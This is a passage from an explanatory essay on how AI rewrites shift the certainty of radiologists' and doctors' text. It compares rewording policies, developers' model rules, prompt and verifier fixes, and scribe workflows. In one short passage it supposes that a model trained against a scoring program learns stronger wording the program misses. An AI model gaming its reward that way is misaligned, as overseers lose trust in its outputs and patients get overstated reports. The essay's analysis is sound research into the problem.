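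The assumed jump from 30% to 90% is much larger than the five-point difference that Wu and colleagues measured. A five-point rise would change the decision only for doctors whose estimate was already between 55% and 60%. But participants in that experiment had formed a view of each statement before they read the AI's response. A doctor who relies on a report of an X-ray she hasn't seen might change her estimate much more, while one who has examined the patient and has other test results might hardly change hers.

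None of these studies examined whether a decision or a patient's outcome changed because a model dropped a hedge from a professional's text. Belem and colleagues asked people which of two sentences sounded more certain, but not what they would do after reading either one. Fox and colleagues came closer by grading errors in AI scribes' notes on whether the errors could plausibly change a patient's care, but no doctor used those notes to treat anyone.

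## How should a model handle uncertainty it was given?

When a model rewords a professional's text, it should normally keep each claim as certain as the author made it and raise any doubts separately. The author usually knows things the model doesn't and is responsible for the result. Other policies also have good arguments for them, and suit some tasks better. Preserving certainty is also hard. When Belem and colleagues explicitly told models to do it, about 40% of the rewrites still changed how certain the text was.

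### Four policies for one sentence

Suppose a radiologist types "Increased space behind the breastbone, possibly due to COPD" and asks a model to turn it into a full sentence. The result depends on the policy the model follows.

| Policy | What the model produces |
|---|---|
| Keep the certainty | "The space behind the breastbone is larger than normal, possibly because of COPD." |
| Adjust it to the evidence | If the patient's record contains a breathing test that shows COPD: "The space behind the breastbone is larger than normal because of COPD." |
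| Follow the user's purpose | If the radiologist asks for a firmer sentence: "The space behind the breastbone is larger than normal, which points to COPD." |
| Keep it and flag doubts | The first sentence, plus a separate comment that the record contains a breathing test showing COPD, so "possibly" may be out of date. |

The case for keeping a radiologist's stated level of certainty is that the radiologist saw the X-ray, while the model has only a sentence about it. The policy is also easy to check by comparing the rewrite with the original. But it preserves the author's mistakes too. If a radiologist hedges twice about an obvious fracture, a faithful rewrite will be as unhelpful as the original.

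Adjusting the stated uncertainty to fit the evidence puts the reader first. The treating doctor cares more about whether the patient has COPD than about what one radiologist thought, and a model with access to the whole record may have a test result that the radiologist never saw. But the radiologist's signature would then be under a conclusion she didn't reach.

Adjustment can also lead a later reader to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the X-ray alone makes COPD 30% likely, and a positive breathing test multiplies the odds by six:

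(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 6 ≈ 2.6, which is a probability of about 72%.

If the model has already used the breathing test to raise the probability in the X-ray report to 72%, a doctor who reads the report and then takes the test into account will multiply the odds by six again and arrive at about 94%. The doctor counts the test twice because the report and the test look like independent pieces of evidence.

Following the user's purpose makes most sense when the text is meant to persuade or reassure. An applicant for a research grant may want a confident opening paragraph, and she knows her readers better than the model does. OpenAI defended a broad version of this policy in March 2026, saying it wants its models to follow users' instructions, within limits, even when some people would disagree with the result. It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what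 is good for society, the company would be making moral judgements on a very broad scale.

This question is difficult in medicine because the doctor instructs the model but the patient bears the consequences. A radiologist may be entitled to sign a sentence that sounds more certain, but a patient who takes drugs for a disease she doesn't have never agreed to that wording.

If the model keeps the radiologist's stated certainty and flags its own doubts in a comment, she gets its information without having her report changed. Reading comments takes time, though, and if the model commented on every hedge she would soon stop reading them. A comment can also anchor her judgement, like any other first answer from an AI. It is therefore safer for the model to name the breathing test, which she can look up, than to write that COPD seems more likely than she thinks. The comment also has to stay outside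 the report, or the next doctor may mistake the model's doubt for the radiologist's.

Sometimes the user gives the model no level of certainty to preserve in a draft. If the radiologist supplies only the finding and asks for possible causes, the model has to decide how sure to sound about each one, using only the evidence it has. She then has to check the hedges as carefully as the diagnoses.

### What developers' rules imply

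The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

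According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value requires a model to be truthful about its own knowledge, actions and doubts. That definition doesn't clearly cover a paraphrase that drops "possibly" from the COPD sentence, because the claim about the patient is the radiologist's, not a report of the model's own knowledge. But the model would be untruthful about its own actions if it deleted "possibly" and then told the radiologist that it had changed only the phrasing.

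Faithfulness to the user's intent gives a model good reason to preserve a hedge. Someone who asks for a rewording normally wants the meaning to stay the same, and that includes how sure they are. Care is another reason, because it includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Radiologists, for example, have conventions for grading doubt, and a model that ignored them would be doing the job badly even if it never made a false statement of its own.

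Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves a similar gap. Under it, Claude should be calibrated about its own confidence, but the honesty norms apply to what Claude sincerely asserts as true in its own voice. A persuasive essay a user requested doesn't count as a lie. A paraphrase of a radiologist's sentence isn't Claude's own assertion either, so the reason to keep "possibly" must come mainly from the constitution's guidance on helping people get what they actually want.

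The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference may be small for hedges, since both companies expect the model to work out what a request to reword text covers.

#### When a request is vague

Whether a model may drop a hedge also depends on how explicitly the user must ask. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes defaults that a user must override explicitly from weaker guidelines that context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing. Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

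If preserving the writer's level of certainty were only a guideline, "make this more professional" might be enough to override it, whereas under one of the stronger defaults the radiologist would have to ask for a more certain sentence. The new Spec treats a related case like a stronger default. Newsroom America reports that users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want this merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. Applied to hedges, that rule would keep "possibly" in the report until the radiologist asked to remove it.

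The October 2025 version also gives quoted text no authority to instruct the model. This protects users from hidden commands in documents they paste, but it means a hedge in a pasted report does not count as an instruction to be careful. The model has to recognise from the user's request that the hedge matters.

When a model disagrees with a user, OpenAI's approach is closest to keeping and flagging. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment". Its example is an angry email that the writer may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as the writer's decision. By the same reasoning, a model could tell a radiologist that a firmer sentence claims more than the X-ray shows, then write it if she still wanted it. The value of harm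 minimisation, which covers the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, might justify more resistance.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report another change in August that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a patient asks how to treat unconfirmed COPD, a model should probably question the premise. If a radiologist asks for a rewording, the model can raise the same concern in a comment and leave her sentence alone.

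Models may not follow these rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own do not yet fully reflect the Spec. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the findings it rewrote as news, although OpenAI had already published several versions of the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An ambiguous request such as "more professional" is one of these hard cases.

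### Telling a model to preserve certainty

Users can put the rule in the prompt themselves. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings, where distortion had been highest. They added three instructions to the original prompts, one after another: keep the meaning intact, add no unsupported content, and don't shift the certainty of the source. The results are averages for five models.

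With all three instructions, the share of outputs that changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The table splits the paraphrases by whether certainty increased or decreased, with the decreases calculated by subtraction.

| Prompt for paraphrases | More certain (%) | Less certain (%) | Changed in either direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 23.9 | 50.6 |
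| With all three instructions | 19.4 | 20.7 | 40.1 |

The first two instructions barely reduced inflation in the paraphrases, from 26.7% to 25.8% and then 24.6%. The third reduced it to 19.4%. A model asked only to keep the meaning therefore doesn't seem to treat certainty as part of it, so a professional who cares about hedges should mention certainty explicitly.

Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting rebalances the errors instead of preventing them. This slightly understates the benefit, because the instructions removed about a third of the distortion in news rewrites and a fifth in paraphrases. But a hospital that measured only its model's average bias might decide that the problem was solved, because increases and decreases in expressed certainty would roughly cancel out. An understated diagnosis in one patient's report does not correct an overstated one in another's.

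The remaining 40% probably overstates how badly the instructions failed. The judge that scored the rewrites had reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain. The paraphrasing prompt also still included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which makes it hard to match a hedge exactly. A radiologist doesn't need that rule and could tell the model to copy every hedge word for word.

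Belem and colleagues always added the instruction about certainty last, so its separate effect is unknown. They also didn't test the prompts on radiology sentences.

### Checking each rewrite against its source

Belem and colleagues suggest that a better remedy would compare each rewrite with its source. They did not test one, but a simple version would work like this:

1. The model writes several versions of the sentence.
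2. A second program, the verifier, compares each version with the original.
3. It rejects any version that sounds more or less certain.
4. If no version passes, the original sentence stays.

The last step is easy to overlook. It matters because a clumsy sentence in a radiology report does less harm than a wrong one, and the original is always available and always expresses the right degree of certainty.

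In the earlier test, the judge caught 91 of 100 strengthened sentences and 99 of 100 weakened ones. A verifier might do about as well. If 40 of 100 rewrites had changed certainty, half in each direction, it would catch about 38 of them and miss two. It would also wrongly reject about eight of the 60 faithful rewrites. Of the 54 that passed, two would be distorted, or just under 4%.

Results in real use would probably be worse, because the researchers had altered the test sentences deliberately, and a natural change from "suggests" to "indicates" is harder to detect. They would also depend on how strict the verifier's instructions were, as Fox and colleagues found when models checked scribes' notes. A hospital would have to decide whether to allow "likely" in place of "probably" before using a verifier.

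An option that takes less work is to put a few examples in the prompt, each pairing a hedged sentence with a rewrite that preserves the hedge. This shows the model what "the same certainty" means in radiology, where "cannot exclude" has a conventional meaning. It doesn't check the result, though, so a bad rewrite would still reach the radiologist.

Developers could also train models on rewrites that preserve the source's level of certainty, or use preference training or reinforcement learning to penalise rewrites that change it. Preference training is a suspected cause of the problem, so raters would need to see the source next to each rewrite. Raters who see only the rewrites may choose the one that sounds most decisive. If a program scores the rewrites, the model could learn stronger wording that the program fails to recognise as stronger, so developers would need people or a separate program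 to check the finished model.

#### Scribes have no source sentence

A verifier is harder to build for an ambient AI scribe, because the doctor may express a diagnosis and her doubts about it minutes apart. Automated checks of what a note contains can work well. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. But a checker that goes through a note statement by statement may never look for what is missing, a weakness that Fox and colleagues call "omission blindness" in a companion paper on the subject. It might accept "The patient has a herniated disc" because that matches most of the conversation, and miss a single "possibly" elsewhere in the transcript.

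### What clinicians want from scribes

The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed had several ideas for how scribes should express certainty. One wanted the scribe to "record what the clinician says" instead of producing its own version. Another wanted cautious wording by default, because "we tend to hedge more in medicine". A third expected to make fewer corrections if drafts included hedges by default, and a fourth wanted firmer wording when the evidence was stronger.

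These proposals conflict. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "It's not lupus," after blood tests that make the disease very unlikely. A scribe that recorded the doctor's words would write "not lupus". A scribe designed to be cautious would write "low suspicion for lupus", the wording one specialist in the interviews preferred for legal reasons. A scribe that followed the evidence would need the blood results to choose between them.

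Recording what the clinician says is the easiest proposal to check, but it needs a rule for when the clinician changes their mind. In one consultation studied by Fox and colleagues, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the three scribes still recorded it as given. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that drafts could also keep an early version of the patient's story unless someone restated the later one. A faithful note therefore has to follow the clinician's final statement on each point.

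Scribes often lack the evidence they would need to express the right degree of certainty. Those that Fox and colleagues tested had only the consultations, not the patient records, although hospitals often connect such tools to some patient data. Several clinicians in the interviews wanted their scribe to read the record. That could help it distinguish confirmed from suspected disease, but it would also give the scribe more old diagnoses to copy. Clinicians already complained that drafts presented historical diagnoses mentioned during a visit as current.

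Doctors can supply some of the missing uncertainty by saying it aloud. Many of those interviewed already described physical findings aloud so the scribe would record them ("It looks like there's a rash on your right arm"), and some summarised the visit at the end. In that summary, a doctor could say that a herniated disc is possible and that the scan is to check for one. Guo and colleagues call for research on these habits and warn that more medical jargon in the consulting room could confuse patients. Explaining in plain language why the patient needs a scan might help both the patient and the scribe.

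Clinicians also asked for personal settings and a way to give the scribe further instructions. Guo and colleagues suggest that scribes could learn from a doctor's earlier edits, under some control. A scribe could learn that a rheumatologist writes "low suspicion" instead of "not". But it could also wrongly use the phrase for patients in whom she has firmly excluded lupus, so it would need to learn when she hedges as well as how.

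### When a cautious default invents doubt

A scribe that hedges by default would restore some lost doubts, but it would also add doubts that the doctor never had. Suppose a hormone test has confirmed that a patient has an underactive thyroid, but the draft reads "likely hypothyroidism". The next doctor may repeat the test, and in a US clinic, the coder would have to record the symptoms instead of the disease.

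The edits counted by Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of the trade-off. Clinicians moved 3,440 note sections towards uncertainty and made no hedging-related edit to replaced text in 56,243. Suppose a more cautious scribe would have made all 3,440 edits towards uncertainty unnecessary. It would still create more unwanted hedges than it saved if it added one to just over 6% of the sections that clinicians had left alone:

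3,440 ÷ 56,243 ≈ 6.1%.

This calculation leaves out the 2,516 sections that clinicians thought too tentative already, some of which would have got worse. But clinicians may also have overlooked missing hedges in the sections they left alone, so some of the "unwanted" hedges would have been improvements. An invented "likely" may lead to a wasted test, while a missing one may lead to unnecessary treatment, so a hospital could reasonably accept several invented hedges to avoid one missing hedge. The counts also rely on a crude word list. Even so, most sections had no such edit, and a hedge on every diagnosis would be a poor default.

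If "likely" appeared before every diagnosis, readers would also learn to ignore it, even where the doctor meant it. The effect would vary by specialty, since endocrinologists' edits already leaned towards certainty and dermatologists' towards doubt.

Guo and colleagues recommend a narrower rule that drafts use cautious wording when the basis for a statement is unclear. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that tentative wording depend on whether a diagnosis is confirmed or still under consideration, and on whether test results support it. A scribe could apply both recommendations by asking the doctor to mark each new diagnosis as confirmed, suspected or excluded, so that any hedge in the note reflects her own judgement. This would take her a few seconds per diagnosis.

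### Changing how professionals work with drafts

The usual safeguard is that a professional reads the draft before signing it. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to review a draft and correct it where necessary before relying on it. This makes the clinician, who was in the room and knows what she meant, responsible for the draft. But Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of unedited notes, and in a simulation by Biro and colleagues, most of the primary care physicians missed errors in drafted replies to patients. Guo and colleagues suggest a standard checklist of what to verify. It could include checks for overstated certainty, such as whether the note presents any suspected diagnosis as confirmed or any planned test as done.

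#### Writing one's own judgement first

A radiologist, like a peer reviewer, could write down her main finding, her leading diagnosis and a rough probability before she opens the AI draft. If the draft changed her mind, she could ask whether she had learned something new or had only been swayed by confident wording.

Existing experiments suggest that this would not fully protect her judgement, though the record is more certain to be useful as evidence. The pathologists who recorded their own estimates of tumour cells before seeing an AI's still gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. People who had reported their political opinions weeks before they wrote with a slanted assistant also moved towards its side. Neither experiment shows whether recording a view first reduced the shift, because neither included a comparison with people who made no record.

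#### Showing changed hedges

Drafting software could show the author which claims have become more or less certain. Tracked changes would help little after a full paraphrase, since nearly every word would be marked. The software would need to highlight only the changes that affect certainty, such as a deleted "possibly" or a "suggests" that became "shows", and put the original wording beside them. An AI scribe could link each diagnosis to the moment in the recording when the doctor mentioned it.

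The general warnings about bias that failed in the co-writing experiments left people to find the bias themselves. A highlighted word may work better because it gives the author something specific to accept or reject. Highlighting could also create false confidence. If the software highlighted three changes and missed a fourth, the radiologist might check only the three and sign. Belem and colleagues propose automatic comparison to improve a model's output but did not test it as a display for authors, so its effect on what people sign is unknown.

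#### Limiting AI to advice

A model could also comment on a text without rewriting it. The radiologist would write the report, and the model might flag a sentence with two hedges or a conclusion with no finding to support it. She would make every change herself, so a hedge would disappear only if she deleted it.

The closest evidence comes from the essays on self-driving cars, where students who revised their own drafts after an expert's comments changed them less, and less uniformly, than models did. Advice from a model, rather than a person, might lead writers to make the same few points. It could also change their judgement, as the wrong suggestions about mammograms did even though they included no text to copy.

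Advice also saves less time than a draft, and time is the main reason clinicians use scribes. A doctor with 20 patients a day is unlikely to go back to typing every note to preserve a few hedges. She might accept an arrangement in which the scribe drafts the history and examination findings and she writes the assessment, the part of the note where she states what she thinks is wrong and how sure she is.
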